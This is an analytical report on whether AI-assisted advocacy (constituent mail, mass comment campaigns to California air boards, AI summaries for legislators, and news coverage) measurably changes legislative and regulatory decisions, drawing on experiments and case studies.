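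Cluverius's findings and the Michigan result both suggest that sending a legislator more messages achieves little. In Michigan, the group that got 65 calls even showed a slightly weaker effect than the others, though the difference could easily be chance. The effect there seems to have depended on whether a legislator heard from any constituents at all. But Cluverius's evidence comes from a survey, and legislators may not respond to their mail the way they say they do.

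The Congressional Management Foundation's *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress* states that the volume of email doesn't change the minds of undecided members, although members and their staff have become used to thinking in terms of volume. When shown evidence that mass emails don't work, one association's head of grassroots campaigns replied, "my boss likes to see numbers".

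There is little direct evidence that officials discount mail *because* AI may have written it. Kevin McCabe, an elected representative, announces such a policy in *Arguing with the machine*. He will keep answering his email, including from people who disagree with him, but he won't treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine contact from constituents. His main complaint is that a chatbot can produce a 2,500-word rebuttal in 30 seconds, while a conscientious legislator might spend hours answering it.

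McCabe believes he can recognise machine writing from its balanced paragraphs, its confidence, and a style that doesn't match the sender's education or background. He may well catch the obvious cases, but he wouldn't know about the ones he missed. Judging whether a style suits someone's education also puts some honest people at a disadvantage, because a constituent who struggles with formal English has the most to gain from a chatbot's help and might be the first to arouse his suspicion.

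Citizens may also stop writing if they expect officials to ignore them. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a planned survey experiment on whether telling Americans about AI-written mail changes how useful they think it is to contact a politician.

### Advice that officials ask for

Some legislators and their staff also use AI themselves. The Economist (2026) cites a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which 44% of state legislative staff said they had used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. In Kansas, some legislators told reporters that they had used chatbots to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote, and others used them for background on unfamiliar issues, according to Startland News. A summary that omits one side's best argument could influence a vote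 without anyone intending it to.

Legislators' speeches also contain text written by AI. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran bills and the Congressional Record from two Congresses through Pangram, an AI detector designed to produce very few false positives. Pangram classed 25% of the documents submitted to the Record in the latest three months as AI-generated. AI-written speeches were substantially more socially progressive than others, even after Decker adjusted for the legislator's ideology.

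This could mean that chatbots push politicians to the left, at least in what they say. But Decker also found that AI use spreads largely as staff move from one office to another, which suggests that individual staffers often decide whether to use it. If the staffers who like AI are more progressive than their colleagues, their speeches might have been more progressive even without AI. Offices may also use AI more for certain kinds of speech, such as tributes to local people. Speeches can also change without legislators voting differently.

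Researchers can also test the advice AI gives. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six language models the text of 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked them to work out the official reasons for each. Another AI model then compared their answers with the real explanatory memorandums. On a five-point scale of overall closeness, the three models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged just over 4.6, while the three open-weight models from Meta scored between 3.75 and 4.

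The models did well on routine proposals, such as those that put European Union directives into national law. For proposals with an unusual political background, they invented plausible reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the top three models, often identified the right kind of argument but supported it with made-up article numbers or wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu argue that this ignorance of local context is a bigger danger to legislators than a consistent political slant. Fifteen proposals are too few to settle that, and Decker's result on speeches suggests the opposite. More capable models released since then may make fewer such errors.

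The test also rewards a model for reproducing the sponsor's argument, because an explanatory memorandum gives the case for a proposal. An adviser shouldn't always do this, since a legislator deciding how to vote also needs to know what is wrong with the proposal.

Neither study measured whether AI advice changed a legislator's decision, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The staffer in Zelizer's experiment may be the closest human comparison, since legislators already trusted him and his briefings seem to have had some influence. If legislators come to trust a chatbot in the same way, its answers could affect them more than even a large number of emails. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen offices AI summaries that emphasise different facts about the same minor bills, then comparing cosponsorship. They would need a larger sample than Zelizer's 81 legislators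 and 16 bills, which left a margin of error of six points for the staffer's effect.

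## Did AI-assisted comment campaigns change regulations?

After campaigns emailed two California air-quality boards through platforms that advertise their use of AI, the board for the Los Angeles region rejected rules on gas appliances, and the board for the San Francisco Bay Area delayed and softened its rules. The emails may have contributed to both decisions, but nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails or that either board would have decided differently without them.

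### Twenty thousand emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules meant to speed up the switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for heat pumps, rising from 30% of heaters in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas heater they sold. The district's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121* records that the board rejected the rules 7 to 5 on 6 June, which left the old ones in force.

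Before the vote, the agency had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that calls its product an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Most items on the board's agenda receive five comments or fewer. These figures come from GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Although the headline describes the comments as AI-generated, it isn't clear how the campaign used AI, according to the article.

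| Question | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Did the messages come through CiviClick? | Yes. Public records and agency staff confirm it. |
| Did AI write them? | Unclear. CiviClick sells AI tools that personalise messages, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using them in this campaign. |
| Did the people named as senders agree? | Some did and some say they didn't. Nobody knows the proportions. |
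| Who paid? | Unknown. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, didn't answer the question. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas. |
| Did the messages change the vote? | Klink says they made "the ultimate difference". The agency won't comment. |

Agency staff noticed that several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address, and that one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the agency examined the emails' language and metadata but reached no firm conclusion about whether AI was used. These details suggest the messages were mass-produced, but not necessarily forged, since advocacy platforms routinely send messages on behalf of people who have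 clicked a button.

To check for forgery, staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

Five replies are too few to estimate precisely how many of the 20,000 emails were forged. With three of the five people disowning their messages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, or from 3,000 forged emails to 19,000. If only 15% of the named senders had been unaware of their messages, three or more of five randomly chosen senders would disown them between 2% and 3% of the time. If 95% had been unaware, three or fewer would do so about equally rarely.

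Even that range holds only if the five people who replied were typical. Someone who had never written to the agency might ignore its query as a scam, or might be alarmed enough to answer. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the replies show only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 hadn't sent a message. A similar complaint against CiviClick in North Carolina gives some reason to suspect more than a few mistakes. Two county commissioners there answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders hadn't written them.

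### Tracing a single decision

The emails could have changed the vote whether or not they were genuine. With only one vote to study, an investigator would use process tracing to find out whether they did. This means asking how likely each piece of evidence would be under each possible explanation. Evidence helps distinguish between the explanations only if those likelihoods differ.

Klink's claim of credit is a good example of weak evidence. Suppose that a consultant would claim credit 95% of the time after a campaign that worked, and 80% of the time after a victory that he had nothing to do with. For someone who began with a 50% belief that the emails decided the vote, his claim raises it only to

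(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80) ≈ 54%.

A text message in which a board member told a colleague that the emails had changed her mind would be much stronger evidence. Suppose investigators would find such a message 20% of the time if the emails had been decisive and 1% of the time if they hadn't. Finding one would raise the probability that the emails were decisive from 50% to 95%, while not finding one would lower it only to 45%, because people rarely write such things down. Political scientists call this a *smoking-gun test*. A *hoop test* is informative when the hypothesis fails it. For example, if the members who voted no had never heard of the emails, the emails couldn't have swayed them.

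The emails pass one hoop test, since they arrived before the vote, but so do several other possible causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a lawsuit | In the weeks before the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's gas ban in 2023. | The reasons that opponents gave in public were mostly about cost and choice. |
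| Local governments | Almost 40 opposed the rules, and all seven members who voted no held local office. | SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors to object. |
| Cost | The agency estimated that switching could cost a household up to $8,200 for a water heater and $21,500 for a furnace. | The email campaign was also about cost. |
| Industry lobbying | SoCalGas and business groups campaigned for months. | The emails may have been part of the same effort. |

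The cost estimates come from Community Forward Redlands' *Air board rejects proposed rules phasing out gas-powered appliances*. Cost is the best-supported explanation for the decision. CalMatters (2025) attributed the decision mainly to worries about affordability and noted that staff had spent years scaling back the original mandate. *May 2025 Agency Updates* (Keith, 2025) reports that by mid-May the agency had revised its approach again because of concerns about consumer choice and economic effects. Resistance over cost was therefore well established before the vote.

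The opponents' explanations fit this. Supervisor V. Manuel Perez said he voted no because of the burden on homeowners and small businesses (his office's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley*, 2025). Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) quotes Riverside Mayor Patricia Lock Dawson as wanting to leave the matter to the market. Another opponent, Carlos Rodriguez, told the board that some constituents were ready to run him out of town.

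But cost and the emails could both have influenced the vote. A member may have known for months that heat pumps were expensive and learned only from the emails that voters cared. Rodriguez's remark supports that account only if he was thinking of the emails and not of his neighbours. Politicians also have a reason to explain a vote by its merits and not by pressure from a lobby or a prosecutor, so their public statements would probably have been much the same whatever the cause.

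The federal government's lawsuits against two other Californian cities over their gas bans could not have influenced the South Coast vote, although people sometimes mention them together. The government sued in January 2026, seven months after the vote.

### The two missing votes

Five of the board's 13 voting members supported the rules, seven opposed them, and one did not vote. The rules needed seven votes to pass, whether the requirement was a majority of the full board or of the 12 votes cast. The emails therefore changed the outcome only if at least two opponents would otherwise have voted yes, or if one opponent and the member who did not vote would both have done so.

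The Michigan experiment on phone calls to legislators gives a rough idea of how likely that is. Suppose the emails reduced each member's chance of supporting the rules from 54% to 42%, a drop of 12 percentage points, which is as large as the increase from the calls in Michigan. About a fifth of the members who voted no (12 ÷ 58) would then have voted yes without the emails, and there is about a 45% chance that at least two of the seven would have. If the effect was only three points, that chance falls to about 5%.

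This calculation treats the members as independent, and the Michigan estimate was imprecise. The smaller effect seems more realistic, since members had been hearing about the rules for nearly two years and had many other signs of opposition. More than 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), from the Orange County First District supervisor's office, credits the defeat to people who spoke out. The emails could still have swayed two wavering members, but on the public evidence, the rules would more likely have failed anyway.

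### Records that would settle it

Several kinds of record would narrow the range of explanations:

- CiviClick's server logs could show when each message went out, from what device, and whether the person named had clicked to approve it.
- Its contract with Klink, and any record of requests to a language model, could show who paid and whether AI wrote the text.
- Board members' messages and calendars, together with any private count of votes that staff made before the first round of emails, could show whether anyone changed sides and when.
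- Correspondence with the US attorney's office could show how seriously members took the threat of a lawsuit.

The vote counts would be the most useful evidence. If seven members already opposed the rules before the emails began, the campaign didn't create the majority, although it might have kept those members from switching sides.

A larger survey could settle the question of consent. To estimate the share of senders who didn't know about the emails in their names to within five percentage points, the agency would need about 385 replies. At the response rate of its first attempt, it would have to contact more than 13,000 people, so it would make more sense to phone a smaller random sample repeatedly. Campaigners for the rules have published a tool that lets people search for comments in their names, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District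 Attorney to Investigate*. The tool can uncover individual forgeries but can't show what share of the emails were forged, because people who suspect a forgery are more likely to search.

Obtaining CiviClick's own records would probably require a subpoena. In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura was writing that spring, and neither appears to have announced one since.

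### A delay in the Bay Area

The Bay Area Air District adopted a rule in 2023 that would in effect have ended sales of most new gas water heaters from January 2027. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the software company Speak4 sent the district at least 85 letters urging more study of the rule's economic effects. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for the letters. Speak4 also advertises AI, but here too nobody has established what the AI did. Ten people whose names were on the letters told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had sent nothing.

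In the spring of 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay, and the Bay Area Council claimed victory. Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of that year. Green couldn't establish what the money was for, and Takemura dates the emails to 2025, so the donation may be unrelated to them.

On 4 November 2026 the board voted 16 to 1 to approve the delay to January 2028. It also exempted low-income owners and homes without enough space or electrical capacity, and gave apartment buildings until 2033, according to Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026). CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters* (2026) reports that up to half of the owners who replace a heater may be able to avoid switching to electric.

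The vote was so lopsided that the letters almost certainly made no difference that day. If they had an effect, it came earlier, when staff were deciding what to recommend or when board members questioned the rule's cost in May. The board's chair attributed the changes to those questions. Eighty-five letters might have prompted some of them, since a few contacts seem to be enough to influence state legislators. But staff could also have noticed on their own that many older homes would need expensive wiring.

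Which side won is also debatable. The board weakened the 2023 rule but kept it, and Sierra Club's *Bay Area Air District moves forward with nation’s strongest water heater standards* (2026) celebrates the same vote. Opponents gained a year and a long list of exemptions if the realistic alternative was the original rule, but supporters saved most of what they wanted if it was a rejection like the one in Los Angeles.

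### The campaigns' clearest effect on the law

The policy change easiest to trace to these campaigns is California's Senate Bill 1159, a law against similar campaigns. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*). The law prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. It also specifies that AI systems don't count as members of the public under several laws on public records, meetings and rulemaking (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI to write their own comments, provided they don't send many more than an ordinary person would.

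Here the documents do identify a cause. The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, cited both air districts in a statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). But Cabaldon introduced the bill on 18 February, one day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation, which left very little time to draft it in response. News of the South Coast emails may have done more to shape and pass the bill than to inspire it. The ban on impersonation, for example, was among the amendments the committee proposed in June.

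The new ban might not have covered the South Coast emails, because it applies only to impersonation that uses AI, and Clevinger denies having used any. California's older law on bots wouldn't have covered them either, because it applies to deception about sales and elections, not air board votes. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed SB 1159, arguing that it would make taking part in government harder and do little about fraud.

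### Mass forgery before chatbots

People faked millions of public comments before language models could write them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received about 25 million comments (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026, *DOCKET*). New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and a college student had used simple software to submit more than 7 million against it.

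The FCC voted three to two, along party lines, to repeal the rules, which its chairman had planned to do before the comments arrived. The forged comments on the two sides may have offset each other, but there is little sign that the number of comments affected the decision.

The South Coast campaign was less than a thousandth of that size, so forging 20,000 emails wouldn't have required generative AI. The number of emails may have mattered more there, because the board was used to a handful of comments and consists largely of local politicians who face re-election. A language model can vary the wording of each comment, whereas many of the fake FCC comments used the same few templates, which made them easy to group together.

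### Comparing drafts with final rules

Researchers can use US federal rulemaking to study influence across many decisions at once. An agency publishes a draft rule, collects comments that it must consider, and then publishes a final rule, usually with replies to the main points. Researchers can then compare the two texts, and they have a dated record of everyone who asked for changes.

Agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, so counting citations, the easiest approach, overstates the comments' influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, especially those from well-resourced groups, to show a court that they considered them. Treating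 every citation as a success would therefore produce about three successes for each citation that came with a change, and some of those changes would have happened anyway.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, looked at individual obligations instead, such as a requirement to test a chimney's emissions twice a year. They examined 36 sets of rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and 70,075 comments on them. They used a language model to help extract the obligations from the draft and final rules and judge which comments addressed which obligation. Software then compared each obligation's draft and final wording.

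The model matched at least one comment to only 684 (5.6%) of the 12,243 obligations in the drafts. Obligations that at least five commenters addressed changed 69.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But agencies may have other reasons to make more changes to rules that attract many comments. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same set of rules, the odds of a change were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 2.87. If half of the other obligations changed, that would mean about 61% of the heavily discussed ones did, with a 95% interval from 45% to 74%.

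Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation didn't seem to matter either. Obligations with at least one opponent changed 62.3% of the time, and those with at least one supporter changed 68.3% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some obligations had both and were counted in both groups. A change could also go against the commenters, since an agency might respond to an objection by making a requirement stricter.

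Most changes had no matching comment. Even if all 684 obligations with a matching comment had changed, they would account for only about a ninth of the changes. This is strong evidence that comments don't drive most revisions, but the matching is incomplete. More than half of EPA comments consist only of an attached file, but attachments make up only about 2% of the comments in the analysis. Organisations often put detailed requests in attachments, so the model may have missed many of the comments most likely to have an effect.

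The software was also poor at distinguishing changes of wording from changes of substance. It classed 58 of the heavily discussed obligations as lightly edited, but when Fan and Yao read the texts, they found that only 15 belonged in that group. The software made these errors because it measured how similar two texts look. Changing "within 30 days" to "within 90 days" hardly alters a sentence but triples the time a company has to comply. Similarly, the Bay Area's delay from January 2027 to January 2028 changes only one digit.

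Spangher and colleagues report much more influence, from a far larger collection of 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies. Among comments that software had linked to a modified provision, they found that agencies directly adopted the wording of 11% and responded in their own words to another 12%. For comments linked to newly added provisions, the shares were 26% and 32%. People who checked a sample of the cases labelled as direct borrowing agreed with 80% of the labels.

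These percentages leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same, and unchanged provisions outnumbered modified ones by more than six to one. They measure how often a change resembled a comment, so the rate at which comments succeed must be considerably lower.

Mass comment campaigns influence rules less than detailed comments do. According to Tran and colleagues, earlier work, including research by Steven Balla and colleagues, found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final federal rules. They also cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued data and technical recommendations. That makes sense for career officials who have to defend a rule in court, where 10,000 copies of a complaint are no more useful than one. Mass campaigns could have more influence on an elected local board, whose members may care how many voters are angry.

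### When a match isn't influence

A final rule can contain what a commenter asked for without the comment having had any effect. The agency may have spotted the problem itself, or the White House may have demanded the change when it reviewed the draft. A company may have persuaded the agency in a private meeting and then filed a comment for the record. Sometimes the agency and the commenter have both drawn on the same court ruling. An agency can also propose a stricter rule than it wants so that it has something to concede.

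Comments can also affect policy without leaving a textual match, such as when they persuade officials to keep a provision unchanged. These methods would miss the South Coast campaign even if it had decided the vote, because a rejected proposal has no final text. Studies that compare drafts with final rules therefore leave out some of the biggest victories opponents can win.

AI makes the matching less reliable. Researchers group near-identical comments by looking for short runs of shared text, so that mass campaigns don't swamp their data. In Fan and Yao's data, about a third of the comments that addressed an obligation belonged to such groups. This method works on form letters but can miss paraphrases. For example, "This rule will cost families thousands of dollars" and "Households would pay thousands more under the proposal" don't share even three consecutive words. Grouping reduces ten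 thousand copies of a letter to one comment, but it could leave ten thousand AI paraphrases as separate comments. Software that compares meanings could group the paraphrases, but it would also group comments from people who had independently reached the same view.

Varying the wording of letters also produces more accidental matches. Suppose a letter that had no influence has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resembling a particular change closely enough for the software to link them. A thousand copies of that letter have the same chance as one, but a thousand differently worded letters have a 63% chance of producing at least one match, if their chances are independent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The organiser could then cite the matching letter as proof that it influenced the agency.

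Language models also tend to comment on most provisions of a proposed rule. When Spangher and colleagues asked several models how to improve proposed rules, each model commented on between 78% and 99% of a proposal's provisions, while all the human commenters together covered 46%. So almost any provision that later changed would have had an AI comment on it. The models were also much milder than people. About 5% of GPT-5 mini's points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of the human ones. A campaigner would presumably ask for more pointed comments, and newer models may behave differently.

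At least seven federal agencies now report using AI themselves to help analyse comments. If a model condenses 5,000 letters into a page and an official rewrites the rule from that page, a comment could change the rule even though none of the comment's wording appears in it. Researchers would need the summary and the drafts of the rule from before and after it to trace the comment's effect.

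## Can a small campaign change which issues get attention?

A small campaign can shift attention to an issue for a few days. When American news outlets, most of them small, published about three extra articles on one subject, Twitter posts about the wider policy area rose by roughly a tenth over six days. Attention can also affect policy, though the best evidence concerns television news and a decision one official could make quickly. People, not AI, produced the coverage in both cases.

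### Counting attention

Researchers who measure agenda-setting usually compare three agendas. The media agenda is each issue's share of news stories. The public agenda is its share of social media posts, or the share of survey respondents who name it as the country's most important problem. The policy agenda is its share of politicians' speeches, bills or hearings. Shares are often more useful than totals, because a council may mention leaf blowers twice as often only because it meets twice as often.

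To find out who influences whom, researchers look at which count moves first. A common method is vector autoregression, which predicts each group's attention from every group's attention on earlier days. With two groups and a delay of one day, the equation for legislators is

L_t = a + b × L_{t−1} + c × P_{t−1} + error

where L_t is legislators' attention to an issue on day t and P_{t−1} is the public's attention the day before. If c is above zero, the public's attention helps predict what legislators will talk about next, even after accounting for what they were already talking about. A second equation swaps the two groups to test whether legislators lead the public.

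News coverage that comes before a political proposal didn't necessarily cause it. If the local paper covers leaf blowers on Monday and a councillor proposes a ban on Thursday, the story may have prompted her, or she may have told the reporter about her plans the week before. The 1992 US intervention in Somalia is a famous supposed case of television driving foreign policy, but influential politicians had spoken out about Somalia before television covered it, according to research cited in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007).

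Political scientists have long disagreed about how much the media influence which issues get attention. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) contrast a 1984 study, in which Washington insiders described the media's role as limited, with later work in which media attention sometimes came before government attention and sometimes after it. They suggest the media may often amplify an issue rather than start it.

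### Three articles and a national conversation

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, avoided the problem of timing by randomly choosing when articles would appear. They recruited 48 mostly small outlets, including The Nation, The Progressive and Ms. Magazine. The main experiment included 33 of them, and the rest took part only in trial runs.

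The researchers repeated the procedure 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. Each time, they picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets agreed on a narrower subject and wrote about it. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks when they expected little other news on the topic, and flipped a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish in. They compared whole weeks, not groups of people, to avoid spillover between readers.

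The outlets published an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area in the chosen weeks and 7.72 in the others, so each round tested the effect of about three extra articles. These led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts about the policy area.

The best-known result, a 62.7% rise in discussion, is easy to misread. King and colleagues added up the extra posts from six days and divided the total by the normal volume of a single day.

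| Extra posts | Compared with | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 13,166 over six days | An average day, about 21,000 posts | 62.7% |
| 13,166 over six days | All six days, about 126,000 posts | 10.4% |
| 4,442 on the first day | A normal first day, about 23,000 posts | 19.4% |

The Harvard Gazette, the university's own news site, reported that discussion rose by more than 62% but didn't mention that this was relative to a single day's discussion. A reader would naturally think that discussion was 62% higher all week, when the true figure was about 10%.

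Even the 10% estimate is imprecise. Each round was so expensive that the researchers stopped once their results were statistically significant. By their own account, a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to about 21%, twice the estimate. They argue that values near the middle are the most likely, but stopping an experiment once it reaches significance tends to exaggerate effects.

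Only about 570 of the extra posts were about the articles' specific subject. If the outlets wrote about a protest by young immigrants, for example, nearly all the extra posts would be about other aspects of immigration. The articles also brought in only about 27,000 extra page views, or two for every extra post. Few readers of an article go on to tweet about its topic, so if the estimate is right, most of the extra posts must have come from people responding to other posts. However, King and colleagues think the page-view figure is too low.

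The effect had disappeared by the sixth day. It was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and in every region. The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the side the articles took, although this result was less certain.

The experiment is encouraging for a small campaign because three articles are cheap to produce. But the outlets already had readers, and they promoted the articles through email lists, social media and adverts. The experiment also took place in unusually quiet weeks. Someone who puts three AI-written articles on a new website would have none of these advantages.

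### More discussion, but the same opinions

King later worked on an experiment that found much more limited influence. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025), Anand, King and colleagues recruited about 15,000 readers of Focus Online, a large German news site, and showed them a copy of its front page with either a true story or a false one. For example, some readers saw a story that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row (true), and others saw one that it had risen (false). The story appeared either as ordinary news or as sponsored content, which advertisers pay for and editors don't check.

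Among readers who saw the true story about crime as news, 68.5% correctly said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. This 33-point difference was still 24 points when the stories appeared as sponsored content from an invented site, TruthExpress.de. But the stories had no detectable effect on how safe people felt walking at night or on whether they supported facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap gave similar results.

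This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because the two measured different things. The first compared weeks with more and less coverage of a topic. In the second, every reader in the main comparison saw a story about crime at the top of the page, and only its content differed. If seeing any story about crime makes people think crime is important, the effect would have been the same in both groups and would not have shown up in the comparison.

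The 2.3-point shift in opinion on Twitter could mean that the articles persuaded people, or that they encouraged people who already agreed with them to speak up. King and colleagues left both possibilities open. The German results make the second more plausible, because they show that a story can change what readers believe about the facts without changing their policy preferences. This isn't conclusive, since Anand and colleagues tested a single story and asked their questions straight afterwards. Some of the questions were also only loosely related to the stories, since a person could believe that crime is rising and still oppose facial recognition.

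### Whom do legislators follow?

A burst of posts is more likely to matter if politicians respond to what people are talking about. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) tested whether politicians do this, using tweets that members of the US Congress sent in 2013 and 2014. The researchers used software to sort the tweets into 100 topics. They then used vector autoregression to compare when members of Congress tweeted about each topic with when party supporters, people who follow politics closely and a random sample of American users did.

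Members of Congress were more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, even after the researchers accounted for media coverage. They mostly followed their own party's supporters and, to a lesser extent, people who pay attention to politics. There was little sign that they followed the general public. The media also often led the political agenda, and tended to cover issues that interested partisans.

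This suggests that a campaign trying to get an issue onto the agenda should get a party's supporters talking about it instead of trying to reach everyone. King and colleagues' articles increased posting by supporters of both parties, so in principle a few articles could influence Congress this way. But nobody has measured both steps together, and Barberá and colleagues describe their own analysis as descriptive, because something they didn't observe could have influenced both supporters and members of Congress. Tweeting also takes almost no effort, so a member who tweets about leaf blowers has noticed the issue but may never introduce a bill.

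### Disasters that had to compete with the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm killed a reported 278 people in India, on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief. The networks did cover a similar storm a year earlier, when there was less other news. Two days later the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which released aid.

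Eisensee and Strömberg used this kind of accident of timing to study 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. About 10% of them made the American evening news, and about 20% received relief from the government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so comparing disasters with and without coverage would be misleading. The researchers instead used competing news as an instrument for coverage. They measured it by whether the Olympics were on and by "news pressure", the time that broadcasts spent on their top three stories over the 40 days after a disaster.

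When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster was about 4 percentage points less likely to make the news and 3 points less likely to get relief. If the only reason for the fall in relief was the missing coverage, then coverage raises the chance of relief by about

3 ÷ 4 = 75 percentage points.

Eisensee and Strömberg's preferred estimate, which uses both measures, is 68 points. Its standard error is 25, so the true figure could be as low as about 20.

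This large effect is limited to disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect of coverage across all disasters is unlikely to be more than 16 points. Regardless of television coverage, the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive aid and many small disasters would never have received any. A few news stories help an issue much more when officials are already close to acting on it than when they would ignore it anyway.

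Competing events might also have affected relief directly, for example by distracting officials. Using the Olympics alone gives an increase of 110 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability, so that estimate must include a lot of random error or some other effect of the Games. But the link between the Olympics and less relief remained when the researchers left out the four summer Games that caused political controversy. The link between news pressure and relief also remained when they left out the busiest third of each year, when officials were most likely to be distracted.

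These decisions were also unusually easy to influence. An ambassador could declare a disaster without a vote, and for most of the period the initial commitment was at most $25,000. The ambassador could also decide within days, while people were still paying attention. The extra Twitter discussion in King and colleagues' experiment lasted less than a week, and most legislation takes far longer.

Eisensee and Strömberg couldn't tell why coverage mattered. Viewers may have lobbied their representatives, or the coverage may have made them care more about the disaster. Politicians may have wanted good publicity, or taken the coverage as a sign that the public already cared.

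### A policy change that didn't come from the public

In *Media and agenda setting*, Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983) tried to identify how a single televised investigation might influence policy, by studying its effects on the general public, interest-group leaders, government policymakers and policy itself. After the broadcast, the public and the policymakers thought the issue was more important, and policy changed.

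Cook and colleagues concluded that the policy changed because the journalists had worked with government staff, not because of the change in public opinion. The case therefore only resembles textbook agenda-setting, in which a story worries the public and the government responds.

One broadcast can't show how often this happens. But it matters for AI campaigns, because a language model can write an investigative story much more easily than it can build a working relationship with the officials who might act on the story.

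Wolfe and colleagues describe a study of American bills in which media attention affected how quickly a bill became law but had no direct effect on its chance of passing.

### Getting legislators to click

A campaign can also contact legislators directly. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy, an experiment they describe in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023). Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The story and expert information emails each came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

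The researchers counted how many offices clicked a link to more material, registered for a webinar on AI, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased this engagement by 28% in relative terms, and stories by 34%. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition.

Clicking a link and attending a webinar are very early steps. The experiment didn't measure whether attendees went on to introduce a bill, hold a hearing or vote differently. Legislators may also have been unusually curious about AI in 2021, when few had dealt with it. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) notes that offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage. So were offices in legislatures with more staff and resources.

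A language model could write emails that tell stories or emails that give expert information. But since the two kinds did about equally well, better writing might not help much. The think tank's name may have mattered more, and the experiment couldn't test that because every email came from the same organisation.

### More articles, but no more attention

AI makes it much cheaper to write articles, press releases and posts, but it doesn't give people more time to read them. Rogers, Dearing and Chang argue in *AIDS in the 1980s* (1991) that issues advance or stall as they compete for limited attention from the media, the public and policymakers. The evening news broadcasts in Eisensee and Strömberg's study are a clear example, because most lasted half an hour however much had happened that day.

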